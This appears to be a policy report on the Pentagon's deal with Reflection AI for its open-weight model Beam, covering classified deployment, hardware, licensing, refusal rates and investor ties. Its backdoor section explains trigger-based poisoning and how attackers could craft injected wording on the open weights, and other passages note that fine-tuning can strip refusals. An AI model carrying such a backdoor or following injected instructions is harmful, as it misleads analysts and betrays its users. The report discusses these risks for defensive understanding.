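*Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the tools Reflection released with the weights. The most useful for an organisation with its own data are the fine-tuning recipes, which are code templates for training Beam further. Reflection also supplied tests that measure how this training affects the model's abilities and safety guardrails, and promised more recipes for self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output.

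The release also includes ready-made settings and a small "drafter" model that make Beam faster to run. The settings are for several popular serving engines, the programs that load a model and handle users' requests. The drafter predicts the next few tokens so that Beam can check them together instead of producing each one separately, which speeds up the answer when the predictions are right.

Reflection kept its full training data private, so outsiders cannot check whether it contained problems from public tests such as SWE-bench Verified. Training on those problems would inflate Beam's scores.

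## How does an open-weight model run on a classified network?

Anyone can download Beam's weights from the public internet, but a classified network is not connected to it. Someone has to carry the weights in or send them through a controlled one-way link, and someone inside has to run them. This is also true of a closed model, so in practice open-weight and closed models differ in who controls the weights, who maintains them and who decides when to change them.

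### The closed route

A closed model normally runs in a cloud that already has security approval. At IL6 this approval is a "provisional authorization" from the Defense Information Systems Agency, the Pentagon's network agency, and it doesn't cover everything a provider sells. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists each service in scope, including backup and billing. A company that adds a new AI service may therefore need further approval for it. The military office that wants to use the service also has to review the whole system and grant its own authority to operate.

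The developer then delivers the weights. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, with armed security and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, according to a news report that van der Weij quotes. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network.

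Once the weights are inside the customer's network, the developer still wants to stop the customer from copying them. Google protects its Gemini models with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while the chips process it, so the server's owner can't read it. Sambi (2026) describes a fully disconnected version of Google's cloud that runs on hardware Google supplies. Several Singapore government agencies were early users of Gemini in this form, according to SC Media. The cloud company Cirrascale runs the full Gemini model on a single air-gapped server that Google doesn't own. *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* reports that the model disappears from the server when it is unplugged.

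From then on, staff use the model much as they would an internet chatbot, except that the cloud operator has put it inside the secure network. For Claude, the operators were defence contractors. The developer prepares new versions, and the operator installs them once the government agrees.

### The open route

With an open-weight model, the customer does this work itself or hires a contractor. Staff first download the weights and supporting software onto an unclassified machine. They calculate each file's digital fingerprint, a short code that depends on its contents, and compare it with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody altered the file in transit, but not what the developer put in it. Staff also scan for ordinary malware. Some older weight formats can carry code that runs when a computer opens the file, so a careful customer accepts only formats that contain only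 data.

Next they move the files across. Beam at full precision takes up about a terabyte and fits on a single large solid-state drive. Engineers on the classified network install it on hardware they choose, set up a serving engine, connect it to user accounts and document stores, and test it. Deutscher notes that adapting a model to a serving engine can take significant work. The settings Reflection published with Beam should reduce that work.

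An open-weight model still needs security approval, because the authority to operate covers the whole system, including the servers, serving engine, user accounts and logs. A customer that rents machines in an authorised cloud can rely on much of the provider's existing approval. TechSpot makes a similar point about Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, whose secure clouds mean the Pentagon doesn't have to build new infrastructure. A customer that buys its own servers has to document and defend much more of the system on its own.

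Approval can easily take longer than installation. Even for unclassified work, ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it was added to GenAI.mil, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

### What the air gap changes

Every new version of a model behind an air gap has to go through the transfer, checks and tests again, whereas a developer can change a model on the public internet overnight. DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable* notes that this isolation protects operations but also limits a vendor's ability to fix bugs or correct harmful behaviour. The same limit would apply to Beam.

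Support is harder too, because an outside engineer can't log in remotely to see what went wrong. OpenAI promises in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) to send engineers with security clearances. Reflection could sell similar help, but it isn't obliged to help a customer that has only downloaded the weights.

Developers also can no longer see how people use the model, as happened to Anthropic with Claude. OpenAI, by contrast, says it will run and update its own classifiers, programs that screen the model's use, and will independently verify that the Pentagon keeps to the agreed limits. It doesn't explain how it would get the information it needs out of a classified network. Most likely its cleared employees would review it inside the network. With an open-weight model, the customer has to keep the logs and look for misuse itself.

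### The hardware Beam needs

The machine has to hold all 501 billion of Beam's parameters in memory. At the standard 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights take up 1,002 gigabytes (GB). Reducing the precision to 8 bits halves this to 501 GB.

At 4 bits per parameter, the same calculation gives about 250 GB, but real files are larger. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, or half a bit per parameter, which brings Beam to about 282 GB. Red Hat (2026) found that a large Qwen model took about 3.3 times as much storage at 16 bits as in NVFP4. At that ratio, Beam would need just over 300 GB, probably because some layers stay at higher precision.

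Current Nvidia servers usually hold eight chips. Vultr's *NVIDIA HGX B200* lists 179 GB of memory per chip, or 1,430 GB per server. Dell sells a server with eight of the newer B300 chips, at 288 GB each, for running large open models on a customer's own premises. The table shows how much memory each server would have left after loading Beam.

| Precision | Beam's weights | Left on eight B200s (1,430 GB) | Left on eight B300s (2,304 GB) |
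|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,002 GB | 428 GB | 1,302 GB |
| 8-bit | 501 GB | 929 GB | 1,803 GB |
| 4-bit, with scaling factors | 282 GB | 1,148 GB | 2,022 GB |

The server needs much of the remaining memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in every open conversation. GitLab's *Deploy GPT OSS 120B with vLLM* gives an example with a smaller OpenAI model on one 80 GB chip. Of the 76 GB available, the weights take 61 GB and the software 2 GB, which leaves 13 GB for the cache. More users or longer documents need a bigger cache. A single B300 has 288 GB of memory, so Beam's 282 GB of weights at 4 bits would leave too little room for the cache.

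Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, is close to Beam in size, so its hardware requirements are a useful check. SGLang, a serving engine, lists eight B200 chips for the 16-bit version and at least four for the 4-bit version. On older H100 chips, it lists 16 for the 16-bit version, which means two servers. This could matter on classified networks, where the hardware may not be new. Venado, for example, uses chips from the H100's generation.

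Any modern data centre could therefore run Beam on one or two servers. Serving a large part of the military would take many more copies.

### Vehicles and ships

The B200 server is poorly suited to vehicles because it uses so much power. Each chip can draw 1,000 watts, so its eight chips need up to 8 kilowatts, before counting the processors and cooling. A large warship has the generators for that and could probably carry such a server in a cooled equipment room, but a truck, a small boat or a drone realistically could not.

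Smaller machines can run very large models if users accept slower answers. Marshall links to a VentureBeat report that Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, runs on two paired Mac desktops. Because Beam uses a mixture-of-experts design, the computer reads only its 23 billion active parameters for each token, about 13 GB at 4 bits. A desktop that reads 800 GB per second could in theory write about 60 tokens per second for one user, if the whole model fits in its memory. A command post or a ship's office could use Beam this way for a few people, though long documents would be slow.

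Even compressed to 2 bits per parameter, Beam would need 125 GB for its weights alone, nearly filling a 128 GB machine. The AI bench (2026), a site for people who run models at home, estimates that Nemotron 3 Ultra wouldn't fit on such a machine at 2 bits, and warns that compression this heavy noticeably reduces a reasoning model's quality.

Vehicles and drones need much smaller models. Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and other devices, can run 7-billion-parameter models, according to the company's *What Edge Hardware Platforms Have Enough Memory to Run a 7B Open-Weight*. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* describes an open 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single H100.

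Open-weight models can work at the "edge", meaning on local devices away from a data centre, which is an advantage where an enemy may jam communications. OpenAI's February agreement rules out edge devices, partly to keep its models out of autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) adds that systems in the cloud are easier to control, or to cut off if something goes wrong. Beam is too large for most edge uses, and a model small enough for a vehicle will generally be less capable.

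### Control over the model

Military interest in open weights predates Reflection's agreement. The armed forces and their contractors saw OpenAI's open-weight models as a possible source of secure, offline systems they could customise. This account comes from a WIRED article summarised in *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

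When Reflection announced Beam, Laskin said that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open," Constantin reports. That is roughly right if owning a model means having a copy to keep and change. But Los Alamos and Google's air-gapped customers control where their closed models run and who can reach them, so the claim is wrong if ownership means that kind of control.

In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon mainly worried that a supplier might shut off its model, but Anthropic had no back door into Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the government's own lawyer knew of no way for Anthropic to change the model without the Pentagon's consent, though he said an audit was under way.

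A supplier can still end a contract or refuse to provide the next version. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms. Beam's Apache licence grants a permanent right to use the copy a customer already has. That right is valuable because replacing a model is slow. *Anthropic Refusal*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, estimated that removing Claude from Pentagon systems would take three months or more. Operators would have to rebuild the flow of data into the new models and check that those models worked as the military expected.

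The main drawback of relying on open-weight models is that they are less capable. Beam trails the best closed models by a wide margin on Artificial Analysis's index. Federal News Network reported that when the Pentagon made its May announcement, officials across the government widely regarded Anthropic's tools as better than competitors', and military users were slow to give them up. A department that used only open weights could not have its models withdrawn, but it would do its daily work with weaker ones. It makes more sense to use the best available model and keep an open one as a backup. The backup helps only if staff have already connected it to their data and tested it, which takes work even when the weights are free.

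### Fine-tuning and fixed versions

An open-weight model also lets the Pentagon fine-tune on secret data without showing that data to the developer. Beam could learn the format of intelligence reports, for instance, or the abbreviations in maintenance records. Closed models can be specialised too, as Claude Gov shows, but the customer depends on the developer to make the changes or provide the tools.

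Fine-tuning takes more hardware than running the model. Retraining every parameter with a common method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the weights, the planned changes and a running record of earlier changes. Beam would need about 8,000 GB, or six B200 servers. Other methods leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra numbers, which takes far less memory but may not change the model as deeply. With either approach, the Pentagon needs people who can prepare the data and notice when training has harmed the model's other abilities. These people need clearances, and AI companies are competing to hire them.

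A model fine-tuned on secret documents has to be treated as secret, because models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them later. Even inside a classified network, staff are allowed to see only what their own work requires, and a model fine-tuned on one programme's files may reveal them to someone from another. For many jobs it is safer to leave the weights unchanged and have the software look up documents for each question, because it can then check what the user is allowed to read.

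A fixed version is an advantage because test results are valid only while the model stays the same. Emil Michael warned in a memo about Anthropic that Claude could "drift", or get worse, as the company introduced new data. Anthropic replied that Claude doesn't change on its own, so an installed closed model seems to stay fixed too, at least while the contract lasts.

The disadvantage is that an old version keeps its faults. Suppose researchers find a way to make Beam write unsafe code, and Reflection publishes a corrected model a week later. Someone at the Pentagon has to notice, bring the new weights in and repeat the tests. If the Pentagon has fine-tuned the old version, it probably has to redo that too, because the same training may not suit the new weights. A closed-model supplier with a support contract would at least be responsible for preparing the fix.

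### Hidden backdoors

A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can create one by slipping examples into the training data. For instance, a model might write sound code on every test but add a security flaw whenever a file mentions a certain project name.

Michael raised this danger in the same memo, writing that Anthropic could "subtly poison the training data" and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" that might contain backdoors. Lin found that he had not explained why Anthropic would have a backdoor. The point is sound as a general concern about AI, but it applies to any supplier, including Reflection.

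Like Antonoglou, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that openness improves safety, according to TechSpot. But inspection helps less with model weights than with ordinary software. A programmer reading source code may find the line that checks for a password, whereas no one can tell from any single one of the 501 billion numbers in Beam's weights what the model will do when its input contains a trigger.

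Testing can't prove that a model has no backdoor, because there are too many possible triggers to try. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or a million billion, possible triggers. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take about 32 years, and a real trigger could be longer. Testers who have the weights can calculate which inputs push the model towards a suspicious output, which is an advantage over testing a closed model through a chat window, but they can still miss a trigger.

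Another way to look for a backdoor is to check the training data, but Reflection keeps it private. Some of it came from the public web, where anyone can plant text. The Pentagon could ask to see the data under a confidentiality agreement, though checking 23.8 trillion tokens would be a huge job. Further fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor but can't be relied on to remove it.

Open weights also help attackers. A foreign intelligence service can download Beam and experiment until it finds wording that makes the model ignore its instructions. It could then plant that wording in a document that American analysts are likely to collect. Fine-tuning would make the Pentagon's copy different, but attacks developed on one version of a model often work on another.

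An air gap makes it much harder for a compromised model to send secrets out, but it doesn't stop the model from giving an analyst a false summary or writing faulty code. To limit the damage from a compromised model, whether open-weight or closed, the Pentagon would have to restrict which files and systems the model can reach and have people check its work before anyone acts on it.

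## Can the maker of an open-weight model limit military use?

Reflection can do very little to limit how the military uses Beam, because anyone can download the weights under a licence that sets no limits on use. A developer can generally restrain a customer by writing limits into a contract, training the model to refuse certain requests, or hosting the model and monitoring how people use it. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models, so they had all three options when they negotiated with the Pentagon, but they accepted very different terms.

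### How each restraint works

A contract binds only those who sign it, and it helps only if the developer can detect a breach and has something to withhold in response. Breaches are hard to detect on a classified network, as Anthropic's experience with Claude showed. Biddle reports that Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Amodei said he did not know.

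The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, and every copy of the weights includes this behaviour, even on a network the developer can't reach. But the model has to rely mainly on the text of a request, so it can't distinguish someone planning an attack from someone planning an evacuation if both ask how a nerve agent spreads. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further, which can weaken its refusals, intentionally or not.

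A developer has the most control when it hosts the model itself, because it can screen requests, keep logs and suspend users. It loses all of these controls when customers run their own copies. On an air-gapped network, the maker of a closed model can exercise control only through its software and cleared staff inside the network.

Of the three, only the refusals come with downloaded weights, and the customer can weaken those refusals. A contract is still possible, but only if the customer chooses to sign one.

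### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI published its terms on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. OpenAI names three "red lines": its models may not be used to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It says it will not supply a model with its guardrails off and that it keeps "full discretion" over the safeguards in and around the model.

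The contract language is looser than the red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes", and it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI also relies on keeping its models off edge devices. That makes a fully autonomous weapon harder to build, but Bloomberg Government notes that cloud networks could also run automated decision-making. A drone with a working data link could, in principle, take instructions from a model in a data centre.

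OpenAI tightened the surveillance terms on 2 March. The added text bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and it covers personal data that the government buys. Covering purchased data matters because agencies can often legally buy information that they would need a warrant to seize. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

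Outsiders can't tell how well OpenAI can check any of this. The government completely blacked out the "System Oversight" section of a 27 February amendment, one of the contract papers The Intercept obtained. Biddle found no such section in the released Google and xAI papers. But The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so the comparison is weak evidence that they have less oversight.

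### Google's agreement

Google signed its agreement on 27 April. According to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), the agreement amended an existing contract and gave the Pentagon access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. A developer that provides API access normally keeps the weights, but Google gave up much of the control that usually comes with keeping them.

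eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes wording from Google's Pentagon contract that was reported by The Information, a technology news site. The contract says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's surveillance clause, and the oversight condition could be read as permitting either use under supervision. The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

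Legal experts cited in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* say the limits in Google's deal carry no legal weight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called them "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Turner wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, Fortune (2026) reports. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against classified work. They warned that harmful uses might occur without their knowledge, the Miami Herald reports.

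Google's case shows that a developer can keep its weights and still have little say over their use. But the Pentagon does have to ask Google to change a filter, so someone at Google knows about the request and could object. The Pentagon doesn't have to ask anyone to make a similar change to Beam, because its weights are open.

### What Reflection's terms allow

The Apache 2.0 licence permits any use, including military use. Its conditions mostly require anyone who passes the model on to keep the copyright and licence notices. Reflection could have chosen a stricter licence, as Meta did for Muse Spark Open, and even added a clause against surveillance. But to enforce those terms, Reflection would still have to discover a breach inside a classified network.

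Reflection has not published the terms of its agreement with the Pentagon, and those terms may include limits that the licence lacks. According to TechSpot, a spokeswoman called the agreement a "shared understanding", which could mean either a detailed contract or a statement of intent. Strict limits would fit badly with the company's sales pitch, since its website offers public-sector customers "full control over governance, security, and long-term operation".

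The Pentagon could also easily avoid any limits in that agreement. If it disliked Reflection's conditions, it could decline to sign and instead download Beam like anyone else. Reflection's bargaining power would come only from its engineers' help, custom versions and future models.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model that would rarely refuse its requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) quotes the phrase "minimal refusal rates" from a heavily redacted contract update labelled P00003. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 that day.

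OpenAI says the clause comes from an earlier draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also denies that the two sides agreed to it. But The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

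It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause. It is much clearer that the Pentagon wanted it, because OpenAI says the department proposed it.

The request may have had an ordinary purpose. A model trained for the general public might refuse to estimate the damage from a missile strike, which is routine work for a military planner. But lowering the refusal rate could remove refusals the developer had good reasons for, and the redactions make it impossible to tell how far the Pentagon wanted to lower it.

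Either way, the request shows demand for a model whose refusals the customer can adjust. With a closed model, the Pentagon has to negotiate for this. According to the companies or reports about them, OpenAI refused and Google agreed to help. With an open-weight model, the Pentagon could make the change itself, and no contract would record it. This clearly makes Beam attractive to such a customer, but the documents concern OpenAI and don't show that officials considered this when they chose Reflection.

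### Law, policy and Directive 3000.09

Hegseth believes the law and the Pentagon's own policies should set the limits. When he broke with Anthropic, he wrote that American troops would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". A serious argument for this view is that voters can replace a government but not a company's management, and that a commander needs to know a model won't refuse in the middle of an operation. Legal limits also apply whichever model the military uses, so they are the only kind that works equally well for open and closed models.

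The main policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in its current version of 25 January 2023. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to OpenAI's contract, it also requires that any AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems be rigorously tested under realistic conditions before the military deploys those systems.

TechSpot reports that the Pentagon has said mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would be illegal, and has urged the companies to trust its oversight. But the directive regulates autonomous weapons without banning them. It doesn't require a person to approve every attack, and the Pentagon decides how much human judgment is appropriate.

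The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. OpenAI says its contract preserves the standards that applied when it signed, even if the directive changes. This is clearest for the testing requirement, where the contract cites the directive by date. The ban on directing weapons refers only to "Department policy", so whether a later policy would apply is more open to dispute. Beam's licence has no such protection, so a looser directive would apply to Beam immediately unless Reflection's unpublished agreement prevents it.

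Critics who want developers to hold firm limits doubt that the law and the Pentagon's oversight are enough. Axios notes that without new laws, the companies' contracts could remain open to loopholes and workarounds. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy institute, says the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. Those cuts weaken the case for relying on Directive 3000.09, because its testing rules depend on the people who carry them out. The Brennan Center adds that Congress and the public often can't see whether military AI complies with the laws of war.

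Some critics distrust the companies as well. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She wants independent assessment. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, doubts the companies' contractual limits because they had already signed contracts to help build "autonomous systems".

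While Congress does nothing, the maker of a closed model can add some protection by setting limits on its use, if it can enforce them, but an open-weight developer can offer very little protection this way. The case for trusting military use of Beam therefore depends almost entirely on the law and the Pentagon's own oversight, and the cuts to testing are a good reason for concern.

### Beam's safety tests

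Reflection and Nvidia both argue that openness makes AI safer. To build safeguards into Beam, Reflection filtered harmful material out of the pretraining data and trained a separate safety model from the same starting point as the main one. It then combined the two through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others (Pogorelec, 2026, *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*).

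The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, Beam refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. The harmless requests probably included many that sounded risky, because plain ones rarely trigger a refusal, so most users should see fewer mistaken refusals than in these tests. But military requests often sound risky, so a planner might find that Beam refuses too much.

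Reflection cut mistaken refusals by 48.7% by using a safety model with 501 billion parameters instead of 100 billion. The company says Beam has the highest refusal rate on harmful requests among open-weight models on the "Pareto frontier", meaning those that no rival beats on both measures.

Reflection also rated Beam's risk as "Limited" in four areas: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over the model. The rating partly depends on comparison with similar open-weight models, so it does not mean Beam is harmless. The four areas don't include mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the uses at issue in the Pentagon dispute.

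Outside firms tested Beam before its release. Gray Swan examined how well it resists attacks, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. Another firm, Irregular, evaluated its abilities in cyber operations.

There is little evidence that open-weight models behave more safely than closed ones. The cloud company Ubicloud found that Claude Opus 4.8 did better in safety tests than three open-weight models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Part of the gap came from the models' written reasoning, which sometimes contained secret or prohibited material even when the final answer was fine. This is one vendor's study, and a result for Nemotron is weak evidence about Beam.

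Openness has a clearer benefit for testing. The Brennan Center questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data on proprietary systems to check them properly. The Pentagon and independent researchers can run any test they like on Beam's weights. But a customer that trains Beam further has to test it again. It could use the guardrail tests that Reflection released with the weights to check that Beam's refusals are intact, or equally to confirm that it has removed them.

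## Why did the Pentagon choose a company that had released no model?

Reflection had almost certainly not trained Beam when Pentagon officials drew up the list, so Beam's test results can't explain why they chose the company. The officials had to judge Reflection on its people, backers and plans, and perhaps on a private prototype. They have not said publicly how they judged the company.

### What is known about the selection

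The Pentagon has not published criteria for the May agreements, said whether companies competed for them, or given a value for Reflection's agreement. No contract record for Reflection seems to be public, and the documents The Intercept (2026) obtained concern other companies.

The selection may have left little paperwork. Reflection's spokeswoman, quoted by TechSpot, called the agreement "a first step in supporting US national security", which sounds like an early-stage arrangement. If no money changed hands, the Pentagon may not have needed to hold a competition, because federal competition rules mainly cover purchases. That would be an innocent reason for the missing criteria, but it would also mean that officials had wide discretion over which companies to include.

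Emil Michael has come closest to giving an official explanation. On the day of the announcement, he told CNBC that open source was "a new effort here at the department", Breaking Defense reports. Later that month he told a conference in Washington that the military would never again be "single-threaded" on one model, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). Both remarks were about the whole group of companies, and he doesn't seem to have explained the choice of Reflection in particular.

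### An open-weight supplier

Michael's comment about open source is the best available evidence of the Pentagon's reasons. If the Pentagon wanted an American company that specialised in open-weight models, it had few to choose from, because the strongest open models came from China.

This explains why the Pentagon wanted an open-weight developer better than it explains why it chose Reflection. Nvidia was already on the list and had its own open models. Meta had been releasing open-weight models for years, and Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) notes that federal agencies could already use them through the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. Yet Meta was not on the list. The Pentagon may have thought Meta's recent models were too weak, or Meta may not have wanted to sign.

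The founders' record at Google DeepMind probably helped Reflection stand out, and they were promising a model later in the year. Investors had also backed the company before it released a model, valuing it at $8 billion on much the same evidence. On 22 May Axios reported that Reflection would also supply the Department of Energy with models to customise for its own data.

The second agreement, with the Department of Energy, is only weak evidence that the company's plans appealed to officials generally. The department may have followed the Pentagon's lead, and both answer to the same White House.

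Nvidia's backing may have helped too. It made Reflection more likely to get the chips to train a large model, and it showed officials that a company that knew the industry well took the startup seriously. Nvidia was also reaching its own agreement with the Pentagon and could have recommended Reflection, but there are no reports that it did.

The Pentagon also had a practical reason to sign a supplier before its model was ready. Michael told the conference that classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on", so he couldn't simply replace Claude. An agreement lets engineers start on security reviews and hosting while the developer is still training the model. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* raises the possibility that the Pentagon could also get private test versions.

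If the model had turned out badly, the Pentagon could have declined to install it. Signing Reflection early therefore carried little risk, as long as the Pentagon hadn't promised it much money. If it had, signing a company with no released model would be much harder to justify.

### The value of another signature

Michael said the eight companies had agreed to let the Pentagon use their tools "for all lawful use cases". Since all eight accepted this, it doesn't explain why Reflection was chosen over other willing companies. But Reflection had less to lose than most by agreeing, because it had no model in military use and planned to publish its weights anyway.

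The Pentagon also benefited from the signatures themselves, because each additional company made Anthropic look more isolated, whether or not that company had a model ready. Defense One reports that Michael called the agreements a "counterstatement" to the Anthropic dispute and a show of support from an industry that had once avoided military work. Officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections to the "any lawful use" standard, according to a New York Times report that Senator Elizabeth Warren later cited in a letter to Hegseth.

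This motive helps explain why the Pentagon would announce an agreement with a company that had nothing to install, but not why officials picked Reflection from the many AI startups that might have signed.

### 1789 Capital and Donald Trump Jr.

Reflection also has a financial connection to the president's family through one of its investors, 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm founded in 2022. Donald Trump Jr. joined the firm as a partner days after his father won the 2024 election. In September 2025, Bloomberg Law cited one unnamed person who put the firm's investment in Reflection at $100 million. 1789 declined to comment.

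If 1789 invested at the $8 billion valuation of October 2025, its $100 million bought 1.25% of the company. At the $25 billion valuation of spring 2026, that stake would have been worth about $312 million on paper. Trump Jr.'s personal share is not public, but partners in venture capital firms usually receive part of the profits.

Reflection was already in talks at the $25 billion valuation in March, so the public announcement in May can't have caused that increase. But an agreement with the military could raise the value of the stake by making it easier for Reflection to win other customers.

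According to press reports cited by Warren and other Democrats, 1789 has also invested in SpaceX, so it had reported stakes in two of the eight companies on the Pentagon's list. SpaceX's selection is easy to explain without politics, because it owned a finished model, Grok, and xAI had already reached a deal for classified use in February. Reflection had released no model, so its selection is harder to explain, which is partly why its ownership has attracted attention.

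### The letters from Congress

Democrats in Congress have sent several letters about companies linked to Trump Jr., but only Warren's 6 July letter asks about Reflection.

| Date in 2026 | From | To | Reflection | Known reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Senators Warren, Blumenthal and Kim | Hegseth | Not named | General assurance from the Pentagon, 10 March |
| 6 July | Warren | Hegseth | Named | None |
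| 4 August | Warren, Blumenthal, Duckworth and Representative Garcia | Pentagon inspector general | Not named | None |
| 26 August | Representative Raskin | 1789 Capital | Not named | Rebuttal from 1789's lawyers, 9 September |
| 23 November | Raskin | Hadrian, Juul, Polymarket and GrabAGun | Not a recipient | GrabAGun denied the allegations; Juul said it would cooperate |

The January letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) came more than three months before the Pentagon's list. The senators wrote that 1789's companies had reportedly won over $70 million in contracts between April and November 2025. They also questioned a $620 million Pentagon loan to Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker that 1789 had backed. They asked for a list of all meetings, calls and correspondence between Pentagon officials and Trump Jr. or 1789's employees since the 2024 election. A full list would have included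 any early contact about Reflection.

The senators had set a deadline of 5 February. The Pentagon replied more than a month late, saying only that its loan office was "committed to upholding the highest ethical standards".

In July, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth what criteria the department had used and why it had chosen Reflection when the company had not released a model. She asked whether any official had communicated with Trump Jr. or his representatives about the award, but offered no evidence that any had. She also asked whether talks with any other AI companies had failed, which might explain why Meta was missing from the list.

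Warren asked Hegseth for answers by 20 July, and there is no public sign that he met the deadline. In the 4 August *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), she and three colleagues complained that they had "repeatedly sought, and failed to obtain" explanations of awards to companies with Trump family ties. That suggests he had not replied, but it isn't conclusive, because the letter's footnote cites their earlier requests and not the one from July.

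In their August letter, the lawmakers ask the inspector general to identify every Pentagon award since January 2025 that involved a company affiliated with the Trump family. Such a review could include Reflection if its agreement counts as an award, but Reflection is not among the 14 cases the lawmakers describe as particular concerns.

One of those cases involves Michael. The lawmakers write that he held xAI stock worth between $500,000 and $1 million while responsible for the Pentagon's AI work, and later sold it under an ethics order for a $24 million profit. They don't suggest he had a stake in Reflection.

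Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, has gone further than the senators. In his August letter (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026), he wrote that 1789 had grown from $150 million in assets to $3 billion since the election, and accused it of benefiting from "insider political influence". He discussed four companies in detail: Vulcan, the defence company Anduril, the e-cigarette maker Juul and the betting site Polymarket. He also asked for a list of every company 1789 had invested in, which would have to include Reflection.

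In November, Raskin demanded records from four companies (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Raskin Demands Records From Four Companies*, 2026). He had discussed two of them, Juul and Polymarket, in his August letter to 1789. The others were Hadrian, which builds automated factories for military suppliers, and the online gun seller GrabAGun. The Associated Press (2026) reports that he asked each company for two years of communications with 1789.

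### The replies

Trump Jr. and 1789 both deny wrongdoing. 1789's lawyers told Raskin that his August letter confused separate companies and misdescribed deals, according to Axios' *1789 Capital fires back at Congressional inquiry* (2026). For example, he wrote that 1789 took the online marketplace Public Square public, but a different company led by 1789's founder did that. The lawyers also said the firm's investment strategy predated the election. A spokesperson for the committee's Democrats dismissed the reply and said the investigation would continue.

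Trump Jr. said in November that he had probably not spoken to his father for three weeks, and that he makes clear to foreign investors that "I have nothing to do with government" (MPR News, *Democrats probe whether Trump Jr.-aligned businesses benefit from government access*, 2026).

1789 also says it doesn't get involved in the government contracts its companies seek, and the Pentagon says investors and political connections play "absolutely no role" in its funding decisions. Both were responding to questions about a possible loan to Hadrian (Kimmins, 2026, *Pentagon Plots Jaw-Dropping Deal for Don Jr.-Backed Firm*). Their statements are broad enough to cover Reflection, but neither addresses how the Pentagon chose it. Reflection doesn't seem to have responded publicly to Warren's question about Trump Jr.

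### Conflict of interest and influence

1789's stake creates a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, even if every official behaved properly. The president's son works for a firm that profits if Reflection succeeds, and officials who answer to the president decide whether to give Reflection military work.

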